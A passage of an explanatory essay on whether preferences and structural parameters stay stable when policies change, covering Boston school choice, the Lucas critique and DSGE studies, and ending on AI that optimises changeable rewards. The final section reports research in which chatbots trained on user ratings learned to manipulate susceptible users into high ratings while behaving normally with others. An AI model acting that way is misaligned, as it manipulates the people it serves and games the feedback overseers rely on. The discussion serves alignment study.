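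The results for individual choices were similar. The old logit predicted a K1 family's first choice wrongly 54% of the time, compared with 93% for random guessing, 59% for the rule of thumb and 49% for the refitted logit. The rule of thumb was much worse than the old logit at predicting how many families would choose each school, because it predicts the same first choice for all similar families in a neighbourhood. On a scale where 0 means the predicted shares of first choices are exactly right and 100% means they are completely wrong, the rule of thumb scored 41% for K1 and the old logit scored 20%.

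The reform also introduced a website that showed families each school's tier. Earlier experiments elsewhere had found that such information can influence parents, but in Boston the effect was small. K1 families ranked top-tier schools first no more often than the logit had predicted, and K2 families did so only a few percentage points more often.

The model's individual weights changed more than its forecasts did. The basic weight on distance went from −0.40 to −0.56 per mile, although for Black and Hispanic families a change in another weight offset about two-thirds of this. The weight on having a sibling at the school rose from 2.10 to 2.62. These changes were too large to be chance, so the refitting test shows only that the combination of parameters needed for these forecasts was stable, not that every parameter is structural. Under Marschak's Maxim, a stable combination is enough. The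 paper's wording changed accordingly, from Pathak and Shi's 2017 statement that the choice models were "indeed 'structural'" to the஁statement in the published 2021 version that they capture stable components of preferences.

A wrong forecast matters most if it leads to the wrong decision. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans on all three outcomes, using the refitted logit with the true applicants as the standard. The old logit with the true applicants put 5% of the pairs of plans in the wrong order. With the forecast applicants it got 16% wrong, and the rule of thumb got 32% wrong, where guessing would get half. In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, the forecast gave the adopted plan K1 access of 96.3%, one of the best figures, but the standard put it at 77.5%, better only than keeping the old zones. Pathak and Shi think Boston might have chosen another plan if it had known who would apply.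 (The standard is itself a model, since nobody can observe the plans that Boston rejected.)

A reward can therefore stay valid while a forecast based on it fails. A more accurate count of five-year-olds would have helped Boston's planners far more than the mixed logit, which took a million rounds of simulation to estimate and made almost no difference. Pathak and Shi advise forecasters to try a range of assumptions about such inputs and report whether the conclusion still holds.

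### Economic models and black boxes

Boston's rule of thumb was a weak benchmark in one respect, because it learned nothing from the data. A stronger benchmark would be a machine-learning algorithm that fits past choices without any theory of what people want. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, by Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, compares economic models with such algorithms, using experiments in which people say how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a gamble.

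Each experiment had its own participants and gambles. The black-box algorithms predicted people's answers better than standard economic models of risk when both were trained and tested on data from the same experiment, but worse when both were trained on some experiments and tested on another. Similarly, the retirement probits had fit the old data well but forecast the new data poorly. An algorithm trained only on small prizes has little basis for predicting how people value large ones, while a formula for the value of money still gives a prediction, which will be useful if the formula is roughly right.

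In these experiments, people know the odds, and their choices have no consequences after the payment. The economic models therefore didn't have to separate what people want from what they expect to happen later. Getting that separation wrong is the most common reason that rewards inferred from behaviour fail under a new transition law.

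## Do preferences themselves stay fixed when policies change?

An observer who has measured a reward perfectly can still make a wrong forecast if the reward changes. The car owner gets a reward of 2 from a year with a worn car, and keeping it is the best rule once the council salts the roads. Suppose that driving a new car for a while made the owner so fussy that a year with a worn one was now worth 0. Replacing the worn car would become the best rule, and the observer could not have predicted this from any amount of data collected before the owner drove the new car.

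### Tastes or skills?

The best-known defence of fixed preferences is George Stigler and Gary Becker's 1977 essay *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and should look to prices, incomes and skills to explain apparent differences or changes in taste. For example, people who listen to a lot of classical music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argued that listening builds the skill of appreciating music, so each later hour brings more enjoyment, while the listener's preference for that enjoyment stays the same.

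In effect, they add the skill to the state. The payoff from an hour of music depends on how much someone has heard before, and that dependence never changes. We could treat the fussy car owner the same way, by adding "has recently driven a new car" to the car's condition. The observer then needs records of people who have recently driven a new car and people who haven't. If a policy puts people in a situation nobody has been in before, the records contain nothing about how they will feel.

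Adding variables to the state can explain almost any change in behaviour, so it is hard to think of evidence that would count against Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable. They were recommending a method more than reporting a fact. Their reason was that an economist who can always appeal to a change of taste has little reason to look for another cause.

Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other institutions shape people's values as well as allocating goods. Sociologists had found, for instance, that people whose jobs let them make their own decisions come to value independence more, including in their children. A policy that changes how people work could therefore also change their preferences.

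Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, use a fuel tax to distinguish three ways a policy can alter decision rules. Drivers might take the tax as a bad omen and start saving. It might make them care more about the environment. Or resentment of the tax might spread until people boycott fuel. In each case, people buy less fuel than we would expect from the higher price alone, so an estimate from years without a tax rise would understate the drop. We can't tell from the size of the drop which of the three happened, though only the second clearly involves a new preference, which might outlast the tax.

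### A fine that made parents later

In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

The theory in earlier sections does not easily explain this result. A fine subtracts a known amount from the payoff of arriving late, so every reward function that fits the old behaviour would have predicted fewer late parents. Perhaps parents stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for being late, in which case the reward changed. Or perhaps parents inferred from the small fine that lateness was not serious, in which case only their beliefs changed. Either explanation could account for why the lateness continued after the fine was removed.

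Changing only the wording of a choice can change what people prefer. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Other people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. A fixed reward function that depends only on outcomes cannot explain both results. An analyst could add the wording to the state, but would then have to predict how people will describe a new policy to themselves.

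Such effects aren't always large. Boston's new website about school quality, for example, barely changed how families ranked the schools.

### Measuring the same people twice

Panel studies, which follow the same people over time, provide more general evidence. In a two-year study, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger (2015) offered around 1,400 people real choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Average patience hardly changed. Individuals' choices were also fairly consistent by the standards of such studies. Some people's choices did change a good deal, but the changes had no visible connection with their income or family circumstances.

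Part of that inconsistency is probably noise in the test. Suppose people's scores correlate at 0.7 when they repeat the test the next day. A correlation of 0.5 after two years would then imply a correlation of about 0.71 (0.5/0.7) in the underlying preference.

Attitudes to risk also seem moderately stable. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch's 2018 review, *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, describes evidence that people become less willing to take risks as they age and during economic downturns, while studies of natural disasters have found conflicting effects. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) found that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns took fewer financial risks. But these people also expected lower returns, so some of their apparent caution may reflect pessimism about returns rather than a dislike of risk.

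Most of these studies did not follow people through a deliberate policy change. If a preference holds steady for two years under the same rules, that shows it is persistent, but does not show that it has what Haavelmo called autonomy.

### "Deep" parameters since 1966

After Lucas's critique, macroeconomists tried to build their models from "deep" parameters, which describe people's tastes and firms' technology. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed how it ran monetary policy under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. This change was a test of the approach, because deep parameters should have stayed the same.

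Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, tested whether preferences stay fixed when monetary policy changes. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999). Each model has one equation for inflation and one for output. The *backward-looking* model is a reduced form in which both depend on recent inflation, output and interest rates. In the *forward-looking* models, which economists had derived from the choices of optimising households and firms, both depend on what people expect to happen next. By Lucas's argument, the backward-looking model, not the forward-looking ones, should have broken down when policy changed.

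Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing an apparent break at least as large as the one observed if the parameters had stayed the same. A value below 0.05 is the usual sign of a break. Each column compares 1966–1979 with a longer stretch of the years that followed.

| Model | Compared with 1979–82 | Compared with 1979–87 | Compared with 1979–97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
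| Forward-looking | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 |

The forward-looking models were the unstable ones. The backward-looking model also predicted far better. With estimates from before the change, its one-quarter-ahead predictions of inflation after 1979 had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation.

These results are weaker evidence against deep parameters than they first appear. The break in the simpler forward-looking model came entirely from shifts in the average levels of inflation and output. Its other parameters showed no detectable change, but the model fitted so badly that a test was unlikely to detect one. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming 1979, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value of 0.019. They concluded that no model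 is strictly invariant to policy, and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to give advice. A break in a forward-looking model also doesn't mean that Americans' tastes changed in 1979, because the model may have misdescribed what people wanted or how they formed expectations.

### How much does the Lucas critique matter?

The backward-looking model's success is still puzzling. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, looked for an explanation in simulated economies where the Lucas critique holds by construction, because people look ahead and notice at once when the central bank changes its rule. Rudebusch generated 30 years of data under one estimate of the Federal Reserve's early rule and 30 more under a later one, fitted a backward-looking model to the whole period, and tested it for a break. He did this 5,000 times for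 each combination of economy and rules.

A test at the 5% level finds a break 5% of the time when there is none. Across the forward-looking economies, the median rate at which the test found a break was 6%, and the highest was 15.8%. The coefficients did shift between rules, but too little to matter much for policy. Similarly, in the earlier example of investment subsidies, if the share of a subsidy that survives into the next year fell from 0.9 to just 0.85, the observed coefficient would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7. The Federal Reserve's rule changes were also mild, at least in these models. Rudebusch found larger effects when he made output more sensitive to interest rates.

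Rudebusch also had to leave out what may be the most important case, in which the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation. Some estimates suggest that before 1979 it raised rates by only 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points for each extra point of inflation. The real cost of borrowing then falls as inflation rises, so an expectation of higher inflation can be self-fulfilling. Rudebusch's method requires a stable economy, so he raised those estimates to 1.1.

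Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, instead used a model that allows for such self-fulfilling expectations. In the 2009 published version, they report that the change of rule altered both the coefficients of a backward-looking model and the size of its unexplained shocks. Once they accounted for the change in shock size, the critique did matter. So how much the critique matters in practice seems to depend on whether a new policy merely adjusts the old one or moves the economy into a different kind of equilibrium.

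### Parameters that were never tastes

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, took a more direct approach. Using 184 quarters of American data, they let the parameters of a standard model drift over time. The people in the model know about the drift and allow for it. The paper's answer to the question in its title is "Less so than we often claim."

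The clearest drift, apart from the Federal Reserve's own rule, was in how often firms and workers reset prices and wages. The model assumes that a firm has to wait for a random chance to set a new price, and treats the probability of getting that chance as structural. But the estimated wait became shorter as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and longer as inflation fell. The obvious explanation is that firms choose when to change their prices, and do so more often when waiting costs them more. The supposedly deep parameter was partly a decision rule, which is exactly what Lucas said would change with policy. (The sample is short, and the model keeps the size of the economy's shocks constant, so some of the drift may be spurious.)

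A parameter can also drift when nobody's behaviour has changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez describe an artificial economy in which people live for two periods, working in the first and living off their savings in the second. Everyone always has the same discount factor. An econometrician who models the population as one household that lives forever will estimate a discount factor that depends on the age structure.

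Suppose the true discount factor is 0.5 over a generation and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. If every generation is the same size, each unit of savings returns 1.5, consumption per head stays constant, and the econometrician infers a discount factor of 1/1.5 = 0.67. If each generation is a fifth larger than the last, savings return 1.8 and the estimate falls to 0.56, so the econometrician would mistake a baby boom for a fall in patience.

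### One household standing in for millions

Taxes can have the same effect. Suppose 60 of the 100 adults in a town work, and 6 more would take a job if pay rose by 10%. Employment would also rise by 10%, so the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in work for a 1% change in pay, is 1. Then a tax cut raises the number working to 80, and another 10% rise in pay would bring in only 4 more. The elasticity is now 0.5, though nobody's preferences about work have changed. It depends on how many people would take a job for slightly more pay, and the tax cut changed that number.

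*Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2013) studies how much this matters for forecasts. The details here are from the 2010 working paper, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide simulated an economy of households with identical, fixed tastes but different earning power and savings. Each household worked either full-time or not at all. They then fitted the usual model of a single representative household to the economy's totals.

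The model fitted very well, but it attributed part of the ups and downs in employment to shocks to the household's preferences, and the simulated economy had no such shocks. Its elasticity of labour supply was between 2.0 and 2.3, while the figure built into each household's tastes was 0.4.

Chang and colleagues next changed the simulated government's policy, for example by cutting the tax on earnings from 29% to 22%, and estimated the model again. The estimates of the elasticity, average productivity, and the interest rate that determines the household's discount factor all changed by much more than estimation error could explain. When they used the original estimates to forecast the effects of the new taxes, the forecasts missed by considerably more than the model's margins of error. An economist could not have foreseen this from the original data, because the model had passed the usual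 tests of fit.

A model can still give good policy advice when its parameters change with policy. Chang and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi, who fitted a simplified model to an economy where firms differ in how recently they have changed their prices. Some of the model's parameters shifted with monetary policy, but the policies it recommended still worked well.

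### A contest that structure could hardly lose

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) benchmarks structural models against machine learning. Xu trained neural networks to predict the next state of an economy from its current state and the next period's shocks. Some networks were trained on data from only one policy, and others on the same amount of data from a range of policies and more extreme shocks. The table shows the errors of one type of network, a transformer, when the policy changed.

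| Economy and new policy | Trained on one policy | Trained on many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, different government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Sticky prices, tougher on inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Rich and poor households, stricter budget rule | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries, interest rates respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| European Central Bank's 230-variable model, tougher on inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

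Wider training greatly reduced error in the first economy, where the new policy moved conditions far from anything in the original data. In the other economies, conditions stayed close to that data, so there was little error to remove, and in the last one the transformer did worse.

The structural models generated all the data, including the test data, and the wider training set covered the policies in the test. The benchmark therefore measures how useful an exactly correct structural model would be for generating training data. Xu acknowledges that it doesn't test whether a network can handle a policy absent from its training data. It also doesn't test whether preferences change with policy, because the simulated economies hold them fixed. One result suggests caution even when the underlying structural model is correct. In the basic economy, a simplified version of that model, accurate only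 near normal conditions, had an error of about 0.80 after extreme shocks, compared with 0.37 for a simple neural network trained on ordinary data.

### When people know what the estimate is for

The people whose behavior is used to estimate a structural model may know that the estimates are meant to guide policy. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2019) shows that this knowledge can bias an estimate even when preferences never change.

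Suppose the government will pay firms a subsidy equal to its estimate of how much they benefit from new equipment. The true benefit is u = 1. Firms that expect a subsidy start investing early to be ready for it, so their investment this year is

m = u + 0.5 × (the subsidy they expect)

An economist who assumes that firms expect no subsidy will take m as the estimate of u. The firms foresee this and expect a subsidy of m. Investment is then m = 1 + 0.5m, so the estimate is m = 2, twice the true value. If expected subsidies reduced early investment instead, the estimate would be too low. If each unit of expected subsidy increased early investment by 2 units, the only consistent result would be m = −1, which has the wrong sign.

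Chemla and Hennessy use the 2017 American corporate tax cut as a realistic example. Firms can deduct interest payments from their taxable profits, so a lower tax rate makes debt less attractive, and firms that saw the cut coming had a reason to borrow less beforehand. An economist who ignored those expectations would conclude that firms were avoiding debt because bankruptcy was very expensive. Chemla and Hennessy calculate that the economist would overestimate the cost of bankruptcy eightfold.

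The proposed remedy is to estimate the parameter and the policy together. The economist guesses a policy, estimates u as if firms expected it, works out the policy this estimate implies, and repeats until the guessed and implied policies match. If the firms know the economist does this, they expect a subsidy of 1 and invest 1.5. The successive estimates are then 1.5, 0.75, 1.13, 0.94 and so on, converging on 1. But this requires the economist to know exactly how expectations affect investment, and firms to foresee the whole procedure.

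People do something similar when they avoid clicking on a video in case the website shows them more like it. Software that treats the missing click as a lack of interest makes the same mistake as the economist.

### Machines that change what people want

In the cases so far, the reward may have changed, but the forecaster had no incentive to change it. A machine that optimises a person's reward over time may be able to achieve a higher reward by changing the person's preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a model in which the reward function can change over time and the machine's actions can affect it.

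Suppose a machine chooses whether someone spends each of ten days in room A or room B. At first, a day in room A is worth 1 to the person and a day in room B is worth 0. After three days in room B, their tastes would change permanently, making a day in room B worth 2 and a day in room A worth 0. The table gives the total value over the ten days, without discounting.

| Tastes used to judge the result | Always room A | Always room B |
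|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 10 | 0 |
| Those the person has on each day | 10 | 14 |
| Those the person ends up with | 10 | 20 |

A machine that adds up the person's satisfaction as it occurs will choose room B. Stigler and Becker's method would give the same answer, because it would treat the new taste as a skill and count the satisfaction like any other. That may well be right if room B is a concert hall, but most people would object if it is a casino, even though the total satisfaction is the same.

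Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to manipulate some users into rating them highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. A high rating from a manipulated user partly reflects the chatbot's influence, so it is poor evidence of what the user wanted beforehand.

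Planning less far ahead helps a little. A machine that maximizes only today's reward would open room A every time, since the first day in room B gives no reward. But it would never introduce anyone to music they didn't already like, and it could still change people's tastes by accident.

Whether a learned reward transfers depends on how well it serves the true reward, but in this example the true reward could be either the person's original tastes or their later ones. We know both exactly, and more data about the person wouldn't tell us which to use. Asking the person wouldn't either, because the answer depends on whether we ask before or after the three days in room B.

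Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the machine should do when preferences can change. All of them either gave it a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. One cautious rule would let the machine influence someone only if they would prefer the result under both their old and new tastes. If someone prefers room A by 10 to 0 now but would prefer room B by 20 to 0 after being influenced, the machine would have to leave their tastes alone, whether room B was a casino or a concert hall.
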